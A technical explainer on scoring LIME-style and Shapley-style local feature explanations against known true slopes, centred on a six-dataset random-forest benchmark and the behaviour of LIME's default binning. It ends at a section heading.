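# Scoring local feature explanations against known true slopes on synthetic data

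## Local slopes, two kinds of explanation, and the score

A local feature explanation is a set of numbers, one for each input (or feature) of a predictive model, that describes how the inputs matter for a single prediction. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default, based on income, age and existing debt. A local explanation for one applicant attaches a number to each of these three features, and a different applicant will usually receive different numbers. A global explanation is one set of numbers for the model as a whole.

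People want local explanations because accurate models are often hard to interpret. A linear model's prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, and anyone can inspect the weights. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, has no short list of weights to inspect, and neither does a neural network. Many explanation methods therefore treat the model as a black box and only need to supply inputs and record outputs.

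These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 means that both put the features in the same order). Disagreement does not show which explanation is wrong, or whether either is. To find out, an experimenter needs a case where the right answer is known in advance, and the simplest way to get one is to generate the data from a chosen formula.

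### The true function and the fitted model

The experimenter picks a function $h$ of $d$ features, draws feature values at random, computes $h$ for each draw and usually adds random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$y = h(x_1, \dots, x_d) + \varepsilon$$

The true function, without the noise, is $h$. The experimenter then trains a predictive model, the fitted model $f$, on the resulting rows as if the formula were unknown. The explanation method can query $f$ as often as it needs to, but it has no access to $h$. The central case in what follows is the benchmark of six synthetic datasets in *Model interpretation using improved local regression with variable importance* (Shimizu, Izbicki and de Carvalho, 2022). Shimizu and colleagues trained a random forest on one sample and explained its predictions on a separate sample of the same size.

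Because $h$ is a known formula, calculus gives its slope in each feature at each point. The true local slope of feature $j$ at the point $x$ is the partial derivative

$$\beta_j(x) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

The true slope for feature $j$ is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves by a very small amount and every other feature stays fixed. If the slope is 2, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. An irrelevant feature, one that does not appear in $h$, has a true slope of zero everywhere. If a formula is awkward to differentiate by hand, a computer can evaluate it slightly above and slightly below the point and divide the change in output by the distance between the two. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) does this with a step of 0.0001. The definition fails where the function jumps or has a corner, and a yes-or-no feature cannot move by a very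 small amount, so experimenters need a convention for those cases. For a yes-or-no feature in a linear formula, the natural choice is its coefficient, which equals the change in output from "no" to "yes".

Real data have no known $h$. A table of past loans contains feature values and outcomes, and many functions could fit the same rows closely while having quite different slopes. Shimizu and colleagues also tested five real datasets, but used slopes estimated from the forest's own responses because the true ones were unknown. *Regional Explanations* (2026) includes a test on a German credit dataset of 1,000 rows and 20 features. Slightly changing one setting of a popular explanation method reversed the sign of 20% of the numbers it produced, and without the true slopes there was no way to check which sign was right.

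Knowing the true slopes still leaves open whether an explanation should match them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between using the data-generating process as the answer key and using the model's behaviour, including any mistaken patterns the model has picked up. They choose the model's behaviour because, they argue, an explanation method's job is to describe how the model reaches its output. The slopes of $h$ belong to the data-generating process. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, objects to answer keys based on that process because, when an explanation doesn't match them, the fault may lie with either the explanation method or the model.

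The objection is easy to put in symbols. Let $\hat\beta_j$ be the slope that the explanation reports. Then

$$\hat\beta_j - \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j} = \left(\hat\beta_j - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right) + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

The bracket comparing $\hat\beta_j$ with $f$ is the explainer's error, and the bracket comparing $f$ with $h$ is the model's error. A score against $h$ measures only their sum, and the two can cancel. Good predictions do not eliminate the model's error. A random forest is the clearest example because its output is piecewise constant, so its exact slope is zero almost everywhere, even where its predictions are excellent. Katakam tries to limit the problem by scoring only the cases that the model classified correctly. This helps, but a model can classify a case correctly and still have the wrong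 slopes. A cleaner remedy is to apply the explainer to $h$ itself instead of a trained model, which makes the model's error zero by construction.

Scoring against $h$ still makes sense because many people who read an explanation of a loan model want to learn about loans, and a faithful account of a mistaken model is of limited use to them.

### LIME-style explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A curved surface looks nearly flat up close, so a linear model can approximate $f$ around one point even if no linear model would fit overall. LIME explains the prediction at a point $x$ as follows.

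1. Draw a large number of samples around $x$ by perturbing it, that is, by altering its feature values at random.
2. Feed each sample $z$ to the fitted model and record the output $f(z)$.
3. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance $D(x,z)$ from $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, choosing the constant $b_0$ and the coefficients $b_1, \dots, b_d$ that minimise the weighted squared error

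$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - b_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} b_j z_j\right)^2$$

5. Read off $b_1, \dots, b_d$. These coefficients are the explanation.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A sample at distance $\sigma$ from $x$ counts 37% as much as one at $x$, and a sample at distance $2\sigma$ counts less than 2% as much.

The link with slopes comes from the first-order approximation of a smooth function. Close to $x$, the output $f(z)$ is roughly $f(x)$ plus the sum, over features, of the partial derivative times the change in that feature. A linear model that fits well in a small neighbourhood must have coefficients near the partial derivatives of $f$. In a larger neighbourhood, each coefficient is closer to an average trend. For example, a line fitted with equal weights to $x^2$ between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, although the true slope at the upper end is 2.

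Ribeiro and colleagues designed their version for text and images as well as tables. Unlike in the steps above, their linear model takes ones and zeros as inputs, which mark whether a word or a patch of an image is present or absent. Each coefficient is therefore the change in output associated with presence, not a slope. Their procedure also keeps only a limited number of features, so that a person can understand the result. Comparing coefficients with true slopes requires a linear model in the feature values themselves. Shimizu and colleagues fit theirs to actual rows of data instead of perturbed samples, and they describe an existing competitor, IML, as LIME with the same change. "LIME-style" covers all of these local linear fits.

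Even for a linear function, the coefficients need not equal the slopes. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that the coefficients are proportional to the gradient (the list of all partial derivatives). In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they reached a similar result for the standard tabular software, which sorts numerical values into bins before fitting. Proportional coefficients put the features in the right order but can still be far from the slopes in size.

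### Shapley-style explanations

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. To decide what one employee deserves, take a group of colleagues, note how much the profit rises when the employee joins them, and average that rise over all possible groups. In symbols, with $v(S)$ for the profit when the group $S$ is at work, employee $i$ receives

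$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $|S|$ is the size of the group, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out $i$. Sarpong and Commey explain that if all $d$ employees arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are already there when $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in profit when $i$ arrives.

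To explain a prediction, Shapley values treat the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP framework on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A "present" feature keeps its value at the point being explained. An "absent" feature needs a substitute value, because most models cannot run with a missing input. The substitute can be a fixed baseline, such as zero or the feature's average. Marginal Shapley values instead use values from randomly chosen rows of the data and average the resulting predictions. Conditional Shapley values use only values that are plausible given the features that are present. If income is absent for a 20-year-old applicant, the marginal version draws incomes from applicants of all ages, while the conditional version draws them from other 20-year-olds. The two versions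 agree when the features are independent of each other. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight Shapley variants that differ in how they replace absent features, so "the Shapley value of income" is incomplete without a description of how income was removed.

Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which the order of adding features matters. Let $f = x_1x_2$, let the point be (1, 1), and let absent features take the value 0. If $x_1$ is added first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ is added and then rises to 1, so $x_2$ gets credit for the whole rise. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. If the baseline for $x_1$ is 1 instead of 0, adding $x_1$ changes nothing in either order, and $x_2$ gets the full 1. Both slopes at (1, 1) are 1 with either baseline, since slopes do not depend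 on a baseline.

In every variant, the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with all features absent. In the marginal and conditional versions, that output is the average prediction, so a Shapley-style explanation divides the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average predicted risk among the features.

### Slopes and contributions have different units

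A slope is the change in output per unit change in the feature. A Shapley-style explanation instead assigns each feature a contribution, measured in the units of the output. If a model predicts yearly medical costs in dollars from height in inches, the slope for height is in dollars per inch and the contribution of height is in dollars.

The difference is easiest to see in a linear model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes two natural ways to credit feature $j$ in such a model, by its coefficient $w_j$ or by the coefficient times the feature's value, $w_jx_j$. The product is a contribution measured from a baseline of zero. Lundberg and Lee show that when the features are independent, the Shapley value is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average. If the feature is height, for example, its contribution for a person of average height is zero,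 however steep the slope.

The following function will serve for the rest of this section:

$$h = 2x_1 + x_2^2$$

A third feature, $x_3$, does not affect the output. At the point (1, 1, 1) the output is 3. The slope in $x_1$ is 2 everywhere, the slope in $x_2$ is $2x_2$, which is 2 at this point, and the slope in $x_3$ is 0. The table compares these slopes with the Shapley contributions for $h$ when absent features are either fixed at a baseline of zero or averaged over, with features independent and spread evenly between 0 and 2.

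| Feature | True slope | Contribution, baseline zero | Contribution, average over 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 | −0.33 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3 | −0.33 |

Every number in the table is correct. In the last column, $x_1$ is at its average, so its contribution is zero. The average of $x_2^2$ over the range is 1.33, so a value of 1 puts the output below average, and the contribution of $x_2$ is negative although its slope is positive. Treating the difference between the slope of 2 and the contribution of −0.33 as an error would mix two kinds of quantity. Shimizu and colleagues therefore leave Shapley values out of their slope comparison. They multiply each slope by its feature's value to get what they call an effect, in units of output, and correlate the true effects with the estimated ones.

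### Slope error

For methods that do report slopes, Shimizu and colleagues compute the mean squared error of the coefficients. The shorter name used from here on is slope error. With $n$ points and $d$ features,

$$\text{slope error} = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\beta_{ij} - \hat\beta_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is the true slope of feature $j$ at point $i$ and $\hat\beta_{ij}$ is the reported one.

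Suppose an explanation of the example function at (1, 1, 1) reports slopes of (1.8, 1.2, 0.3) when the true slopes are (2, 2, 0). The differences are 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3. Their squares, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.09, add up to 0.77, and dividing by the three features gives a slope error of 0.257. Because squaring gives more weight to larger differences, $x_2$ alone accounts for 83% of the total.

Whether a slope error of 0.257 is good depends on how large the true slopes are. In equation learning, which also compares estimates with known functions, *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks* (2026) warns that mean squared errors have squared units and are not directly comparable between functions of different magnitude. This report adds two numbers to help readers interpret the error, neither of which comes from the benchmark papers. The zero-explanation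 score is the slope error of an explanation that reports zero for every feature at every point, which equals the average squared true slope. In the example it is (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or 2.667. The normalised slope error is the slope error divided by the zero-explanation score, here 0.257/2.667, or 9.6%.

A normalised slope error of 100% means that the explanation did no better than reporting zero for every slope, and the error can be higher still. If an explanation makes every slope 10% too large, its normalised slope error is 1%. If it makes every slope 50% too small, the error is 25%. The 9.6% in the example is equivalent to getting every slope wrong by about 31%. Normalising also stops irrelevant features from lowering the error. If the example had 17 more of them, all correctly reported as zero, the slope error would fall from 0.257 to 0.039 without any improvement on the features that matter,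 while the normalised error would stay at 9.6%. The normalised error is undefined only if the true slopes are zero at every point tested.

Many benchmarks compare rankings instead. Katakam, for instance, converts each explanation to absolute values that sum to 1, then checks the order of the features, the overlap among the top few and the share that goes to irrelevant ones. This discards sign and scale. Applied to slopes, the conversion would turn the true (2, 2, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0). It would give the same result for the explanations (−2, −2, 0) and (20, 20, 0), whose normalised slope errors are 400% and 8,100%. Akhavan Rahnama nevertheless suggests that rankings may suit tabular data better, because software usually shows users a sorted list of features and because ranks allow comparison between methods whose outputs have different units. That is reasonable if the user only wants to know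 which features matter most, but an applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would raise or lower the predicted risk needs the sign.

Squared error depends on the units of each feature, even after normalising. If $x_2$ in the example is a length in metres and the experimenter switches to centimetres, its true slope falls from 2 to 0.02 and the reported slope from 1.2 to 0.012. The explanation is still 40% too low on $x_2$, but this error now adds almost nothing to the total, and the normalised slope error drops from 9.6% to 3.3%. The score is easiest to interpret when all features share a similar range. They do within each of Shimizu and colleagues' synthetic datasets, where every feature is either spread evenly between 0 and 1 or takes only those two values.

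## Six synthetic datasets with twenty features

Shimizu and colleagues built their 2022 benchmark to test two explanation methods of their own, VarImp and SupClus, against LIME and IML. They argued that existing methods work poorly with irrelevant features and curved relationships, and four of the six datasets have one or both. Every dataset has 20 features, and the noise is normally distributed with variance 1.

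Shimizu and colleagues trained the random forest on the noisy outputs with its default settings. Each method then returned 20 slopes for every point in a separate sample reserved for explanation.

| Dataset | True function | True slopes | Zero-explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two relevant features | $1 + 5x_1 - 5x_2$ | 5 and −5, then eighteen zeros | 2.5 |
| 2. Tent | $20x_1$ up to $x_1 = 0.5$, then $20 - 20x_1$ | 20, then −20; nineteen zeros | 20 |
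| 3. All relevant, continuous | $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - \dots - x_{20}$ | 1 and −1 in turn | 1 |
| 4. All relevant, binary | same as dataset 3 | 1 and −1 in turn | 1 |
| 5. Step | $20x_1$ if $1/3 \le x_1 \le 2/3$, otherwise 0 | 20 in the middle third, otherwise 0; nineteen zeros | 6.67 |
| 6. Sine | $20\sin(2\pi x_1)$ | $40\pi\cos(2\pi x_1)$; nineteen zeros | 394.8 |

The features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in dataset 4, where each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last column follows from the slopes. In dataset 1, two features have a squared slope of 25, and averaging over all 20 features gives 2.5. The slope of the sine ranges from −126 to 126, and its square averages 7,896, which gives 394.8 when divided by 20. Across the six datasets, the scores differ by a factor of almost 400.

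### How VarImp and SupClus work

All four methods fit straight lines to the forest's predictions. LIME and IML treat all 20 features alike when measuring how close a sample is to the point being explained, which is a serious handicap when only one feature matters.

The sine data show why. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so the 19 irrelevant features add about 3.2 to the squared distance between two rows, with a standard deviation of 0.86. Moving $x_1$ across its whole range adds only 1. If a row's weight is $\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$, where $d$ is the distance and the bandwidth $h$ is 0.25, a row half a cycle away on the sine loses 86% of its weight, as it should. But a change of one standard deviation in the irrelevant features' contribution changes the weight almost a thousandfold, so a few rows dominate the fit by chance. A wider bandwidth prevents this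 but also gives weight to rows from the whole sine.

VarImp changes the distance. It trains a second random forest to predict the outputs of the first one, then shuffles the values of one feature at a time and records how much the squared error rises for the point in question. That rise is the local importance of the feature. Dividing each importance by the total gives weights $v_{ij}$ for point $i$ that add up to 1, and the squared distance from point $i$ to row $l$ becomes

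$$d^2(x_i, x_l) = \sum_{j=1}^{20} v_{ij}\,(x_{ij} - x_{lj})^2$$

If only $x_1$ matters, $v_{i1}$ is close to 1 and the distance is roughly the difference in $x_1$. The neighbours of a point are then the rows with a similar $x_1$, whatever their other 19 values. VarImp fits its weighted linear model to these rows by forward stepwise selection, which adds features one at a time up to a user-set maximum. Shimizu and colleagues set this maximum to 20. If all 20 features matter equally, every weight is about 1/20 and the distance is the ordinary distance scaled down, so VarImp has no advantage except perhaps from the stepwise selection.

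SupClus takes the local coefficients that VarImp produces and groups points with similar coefficients, using spectral clustering, which can find irregularly shaped groups. It then fits one linear model to the forest's predictions in each group and assigns that model's slopes to every point in the group. Shimizu and colleagues tried one to five groups and kept the number that best fit the forest. The tent needs only two groups, one for the rising half and one for the falling half. Ordinary clustering on the feature values does not find these halves, because the 19 irrelevant features outweigh $x_1$ there as well.

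Grouping by slopes keeps the sign, which can be needed to tell regimes apart. *Regional Explanations*, a later work that also groups points by how the features act on the output, gives an example where the output is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is at least 0 and $-x_2$ otherwise. If importance is the squared change in output when a feature is left out, both features have importance $x_2^2$ in both regimes, so no clustering on importance can separate them. Clustering on slopes can, because the slope in $x_2$ is 1 in the first regime and −1 in the second.

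### The published errors, before and after normalising

The next table gives all the slope errors that Shimizu and colleagues published. The figure in brackets is the normalised slope error.

| Dataset | VarImp | SupClus | LIME | IML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two relevant features | 0.085 (3%) | 0.094 (4%) | 0.229 (9%) | 0.093 (4%) |
| 2. Tent | 4.484 (22%) | 1.862 (9%) | 13.303 (67%) | 14.851 (74%) |
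| 3. All relevant, continuous | 0.412 (41%) | 0.414 (41%) | 0.429 (43%) | 0.417 (42%) |
| 4. All relevant, binary | 0.290 (29%) | 0.289 (29%) | 0.347 (35%) | 0.293 (29%) |
| 5. Step | 1.609 (24%) | 0.923 (14%) | 4.236 (64%) | 4.735 (71%) |
| 6. Sine | 61.726 (16%) | 186.507 (47%) | 376.778 (95%) | 411.008 (104%) |

The main claim of Shimizu and colleagues is well supported. On the tent, the step and the sine, their two methods have far lower errors than LIME and IML. VarImp's lead on the sine is the largest in the table, and SupClus is best on the tent and the step, where a few straight pieces are enough.

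Normalising also shows how bad the losing scores are. LIME's slopes for the sine are barely better than a list of zeros, because its neighbourhoods mix rising and falling stretches. IML's are slightly worse than a list of zeros, which is possible because a wrong slope can produce a larger error than a slope of zero. An extreme case is a single straight line fitted to the whole sine. The curve is high in the first half and low in the second, so the line falls, with a slope of −38. The true slopes average zero over the full cycle, so any constant slope adds its own square to the error without reducing the error elsewhere. The line's slope error is about 468, or 118% of the zero explanation's. IML's 411 lies between the two.

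SupClus does worse on the sine than its design would suggest. The sine rises, falls and rises again. Three straight lines fitted to these stretches of the true function would have a slope error of 21%, but SupClus scored 47%, even though it could use up to five groups. One possible reason is that the two rising stretches have the same slopes. A method that groups points by slope alone may group the two stretches together and fit one line to both. That line would have a slope of about −30, although the sine rises at an average rate of 80 in each stretch. The constants of the local lines would distinguish the two stretches, but Shimizu and colleagues say only that they cluster the local coefficients, which may or may not include the constants. They also say that the sine needs a separate explanation for each point.

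The normalised errors, given in brackets, also change which datasets look easy. By raw error, VarImp does far worse on the sine than on any other dataset, and quite well on datasets 3 and 4. After normalisation, the sine is its second-best result, at 16%, and datasets 3 and 4 are its two worst. Shimizu and colleagues write that all methods have low errors on those two datasets, but the errors are low only because the slopes are small. An explanation with a normalised error of 41% is as inaccurate as one that gets every slope wrong by 64%.

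Shimizu and colleagues also ran a more common check, correlating each local model's prediction with the forest's prediction at the same point. This check would have missed most of this, because all the methods did well on it on all six datasets. A local line can pass through the right height at its own point and still have the wrong slope. Their plots of local slopes are more informative. They show the forest's predictions against one feature, with short line segments at sample points for the reported slopes. On the sine, VarImp's segments are the closest to the true slopes. They also found that LIME and IML gave large effects to irrelevant features at a single point on the rising half of the tent.

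### Why the methods tie when every feature matters

On dataset 3 the four errors lie between 0.412 and 0.429, a loss of about 40% of the available score, although the methods differ in how they draw samples, measure distance and select features. The true function is linear, and a straight line fitted to a linear function has the right slopes at any bandwidth, so the choice of neighbourhood should not add error. The most likely cause is the random forest, the one thing the methods had in common.

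Suppose the forest responds too weakly to each feature, so that its local trend is only a fraction $c$ of the true slope, and the explanation methods report this trend correctly. The normalised slope error is then $(1-c)^2$. Setting $c = 0.36$ gives 0.41, almost exactly the error in the table for dataset 3. Dataset 4 would need $c = 0.46$. Random scatter in the reported slopes would also raise the error, so the reported slopes on dataset 3 must average at least 36% of the true slopes, and could be closer to them if scatter accounts for part of the 0.41.

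This possibility is an inference that Shimizu and colleagues do not discuss, but other work on random forests supports it. In *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions*, Malhotra and Karanicolas (2020) trained forests on a noise-free linear function of eight features. Even with a very large sample, the predictions were too low where the true value was high and too high where it was low. For a linear function, this means the slopes are too flat. The problem got slightly worse with more relevant features and did not go away when every split could choose among all of them. Gradient boosting, which builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, showed no sign of it.

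Their explanation is that a tree's prediction is the average output of the training rows in the same final group. When there are many features, some are not used in the splits that lead to a given group. The group then contains rows with both high and low values of those features, and averaging the rows removes the features' effect. Adding more trees does not help, since each tree has the same tendency. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) also identifies smooth trends as a weakness of standard forests, using an example with 20 features spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in most of these datasets. It proposes fitting a local linear regression with weights taken from the forest.

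The amount of flattening should depend on how easily the forest can detect each feature. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) studies a simplified random forest made of linear models, where only a random subset of features is available at each step. This randomness shrinks the coefficients, but less for features that the procedure is more likely to select. The three linear datasets fit this pattern. In dataset 3, each feature contributes 0.08 to the variance of the output, compared with 1 from the noise. In dataset 4, each contributes 0.25, and a single split captures the whole effect of a binary feature. In dataset 1, the two relevant features contribute 2.1 each. VarImp's normalised errors are 41% on dataset 3, 29% on dataset 4 and 3% on dataset 1.

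In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result. They trained a forest on 1,000 rows in which the output was the sum of ten features plus noise. They then fitted a line to the forest's predictions against one of the features, and its slope was close to the correct value. Their appendix says that forests typically shrink such slopes by a factor between 0 and 1, but in this example the shrinkage was too small to matter. This may be because each feature contributed as much variance as the noise did, 12 times as much as in dataset 3. The example shows that forests don't always flatten slopes severely, even when all the features matter equally.

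The forest probably also contributed to the errors on the datasets with many irrelevant features. By default, R's standard random forest software considers a random third of the features at each split. If Shimizu and colleagues used it, each split had 6 of the 20 features to choose from. On the tent, step and sine data, 70% of these draws would leave out $x_1$, the only feature that matters. *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (2024) tests the effect of this setting by adding one, three and five irrelevant features to two synthetic datasets. With more irrelevant features, each split needed to consider more features to keep the bias low. Four of the benchmark's datasets have 18 or 19 irrelevant features, and the benchmark uses the default throughout.

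VarImp's result on the sine is consistent with this. If it used a bandwidth of 0.05, the narrowest that Shimizu and colleagues tried, and gave all the weight to $x_1$, averaging over the neighbourhood would lower the slopes by only about 5% and produce a normalised error of 0.2%. Slopes would have to be 40% too low to produce the published error of 16%, so most of that error would have to come from something other than the averaging.

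Replacing the forest with a linear regression on datasets 3 and 4 would be a simple way to test whether the forest is responsible. If it is, all four errors should drop to nearly zero. The current results on these two datasets provide very little evidence about which explanation method is best. Flattened slopes may even be correct if an explanation is meant to describe the model.

### A step function with no slope at its jumps

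The formula for dataset 5 jumps from 0 to 6.67 at $x_1 = 1/3$ and drops from 13.33 to 0 at $x_1 = 2/3$. It has no slope at either jump, but a randomly drawn point almost never falls exactly on one, so this does not affect the calculation of the true slopes. The jumps do affect what a good explanation should report nearby. A line fitted across the drop at 2/3 is steeply negative, which fairly summarises what happens when $x_1$ increases a little. But the true slope is 20 just before the drop and 0 just after it, so the steep line has a large error under the score. With a narrower neighbourhood, fewer points are close enough to the jump to be affected, but the lines fitted across it are steeper. The total error rises because the score squares the errors.

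This makes the published results for dataset 5 puzzling. One straight line fitted to the whole formula has a slope of 0.74 and a slope error of 6.2. Local lines fitted to the formula with a bandwidth of 0.2 in $x_1$ have an error of about 20, three times the zero-explanation score, and narrower bandwidths give larger errors. Yet the published errors are 4.7 for IML, 4.2 for LIME and 1.6 for VarImp. Flattening by the forest doesn't explain this, because shrinking all the slopes towards zero only moves the error towards 6.67.

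The numbers would make more sense if the simulated function had no jumps and was flat at first, rose with a slope of 20 through the middle third, and then stayed flat. The true slopes and the zero-explanation score would be the same as in the table. A single straight line would then have a slope error of 4.9, close to the results of LIME and IML, and a local method could do much better. The printed formula may differ from the one Shimizu and colleagues simulated, but this is only a guess. Until someone reruns the dataset, its results deserve less weight than those for the tent and the sine.

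### Settings, sample size and choice of functions

Shimizu and colleagues used bandwidths between 0.05 and 4.00 for VarImp, LIME and IML, which they chose by looking at the local slope plots and the slope error. Somebody explaining a real model cannot do this, because calculating the slope error requires the true slopes, so the published errors are probably lower than a user should expect. The comparison between methods is less affected, because the bandwidths for all three were chosen the same way and SupClus builds on VarImp. Shimizu and colleagues also plotted the slope error over a range of bandwidths and report that VarImp's was lower than LIME's and IML's across different values. However, the same bandwidth is not equivalent across methods. VarImp's weights add up to 1, so no two points can be more than 1 apart, while an unweighted distance over 20 features can reach 4.5.

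*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2025), the manual for a slightly later version of the R package for LIME, describes two defaults that would have spoiled the comparison. The package sorts each continuous feature into four bins, and it ignores the bandwidth unless the user replaces the standard distance measure. *LocalModel*, the manual page for IML's local regression, describes the same bandwidth rule, along with a default limit of three features and a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Shimizu and colleagues report results for different bandwidths and state that they allowed all 20 features, so they evidently changed some defaults.

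The results for dataset 1 indicate that LIME's binning was switched off, although the paper does not state this. With binning, the coefficient of $x_1$ is the difference in output between the point's own quarter of the range and the other three quarters. For a true slope of 5, those differences are about −2.5, −0.8, 0.8 and 2.5. Because they average zero, they cannot match a constant slope. The slope error would be about 2.8, more than for a list of zeros, whereas LIME's published error is 0.229. That is still more than twice the error of the other methods on this dataset, possibly because, without binning, the package draws its perturbed values from a smooth estimate of the distribution or from a normal curve. Either will place some samples below 0 or above 1, where a random forest's output stops changing.

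The paper never gives the sample size, which would help show how much of the forest's error comes from a lack of data. The slope-error table also has no error bars, so VarImp's lead over IML on dataset 1, 0.085 against 0.093, could easily be chance. The gap on the sine, 62 against 377 for LIME, is probably too wide to be chance.

Shimizu and colleagues designed both the test and two of the four methods in it, and the functions they chose suit those two. All the curved or broken functions depend on $x_1$ alone. This is the ideal case for VarImp, because its weighted distance then reduces a problem with 20 features to one with a single feature. Whenever more than one feature matters, the function is linear. No dataset has many relevant features with curved effects, where weighting by importance would leave the neighbourhoods almost as sparse as before. The datasets also include no interactions,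 in which the slope of one feature depends on the value of another.

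## What LIME returns when the answer can be computed exactly

In all six of those datasets, the explanation methods explained a random forest rather than the true function. If LIME queries the true function directly and that function is simple, algebra gives the coefficients that LIME would return with unlimited samples. Any difference between those coefficients and the true slopes comes from LIME itself.

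### With bins, a coefficient compares two averages

The LIME documentation's *lime package* page lists binning as the default for numerical features in the standard Python software, with bins cut at the quartiles of the training data, so that each of the four holds a quarter of the rows. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg describe the procedure in detail:

1. For each sample, pick one of the four bins at random for every feature, then draw a value inside that bin.
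2. Query the model at these values.
3. Replace each value with a 1 if it lies in the same bin as the point of interest, and with a 0 if it doesn't.
4. Weight each sample by its number of zeros. With $k$ zeros and a bandwidth of $b$, the weight is $\exp(-k/2b^2)$.
5. Fit a linear model to the ones and zeros.

The link with slopes breaks at step 3. The linear model has no access to a feature's value, only to whether the value lies in the right bin, so its coefficient cannot be an amount of output per unit of the feature. For a linear function with slope $a_j$ in feature $j$, the formulas that Garreau and von Luxburg proved simplify to

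$$\hat\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(\text{average } x_j \text{ inside the point's bin} - \text{average } x_j \text{ outside it}\bigr)$$

For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, values in the lowest bin average 0.125 and the rest average 0.625, so the multiplier in brackets is −1/2. In the other three bins it is −1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. A feature that always raises the output therefore gets a negative coefficient in the lower half of its range, because a low value gives a lower output than a typical value would.

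LIME's default binned coefficient is therefore a kind of contribution. It equals the slope times four thirds of the gap between the bin's average and the feature's overall average. The Shapley value for a linear function is the slope times the gap between the feature's own value and its overall average, so LIME's coefficient is a coarse and somewhat inflated version of the Shapley value.

When a function is curved, LIME's coefficient can have the opposite sign to the true slope. The function $20\sin(2\pi x_1)$ averages about 12.7 in each of the first two quarters of its range and −12.7 in each of the last two, which gives coefficients of about 17 and −17. The curve rises in the first and fourth quarters and falls in the second and third, so the coefficient and the slope have opposite signs in the second and fourth. All points that share the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from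 sampling noise, however much the slope varies between them.

*Explaining the Explainer*, the earlier of the two analyses, contains an example with ten features and the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$. With a bandwidth of 1, Garreau and von Luxburg found coefficients of about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, and zero for the eight irrelevant features apart from sampling noise. The first coefficient is almost three times the size of the second, although the slopes are equally steep, because each coefficient is the slope times a factor that differs between features and depends on where the point lies. The coefficients can therefore put features in the wrong order. If the slope in $x_1$ were 5, its coefficient would be about 5.7, still larger in magnitude than that of $x_2$, whose slope would be twice as steep.

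In that analysis, the weights depend on the actual distance between a sample and the point, so the averages inside and outside a bin change with the bandwidth. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the two averages for $x_2$ are equal, so its coefficient is zero, while that of $x_1$ is not. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should infer little from the size of the coefficients. Scoring these coefficients as slopes would give a normalised slope error of 18% at a bandwidth of 1 and at least 50% at 0.53, even though LIME computed what it was set up to compute.

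The software's own weights remove this problem. They depend only on the number of mismatched bins, so a sample outside the point's bin gets the same weight whichever other bin it is in. For a linear function, the bandwidth cancels out, but the number of bins still matters. With five bins, the feature's average inside the middle bin equals its average outside, so the coefficient there is zero for any slope. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear function of ten features, at a point near the centre of the data. The coefficients were clearly nonzero with four bins, but all fell close to zero with five.

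### The default bandwidth covers most of the data

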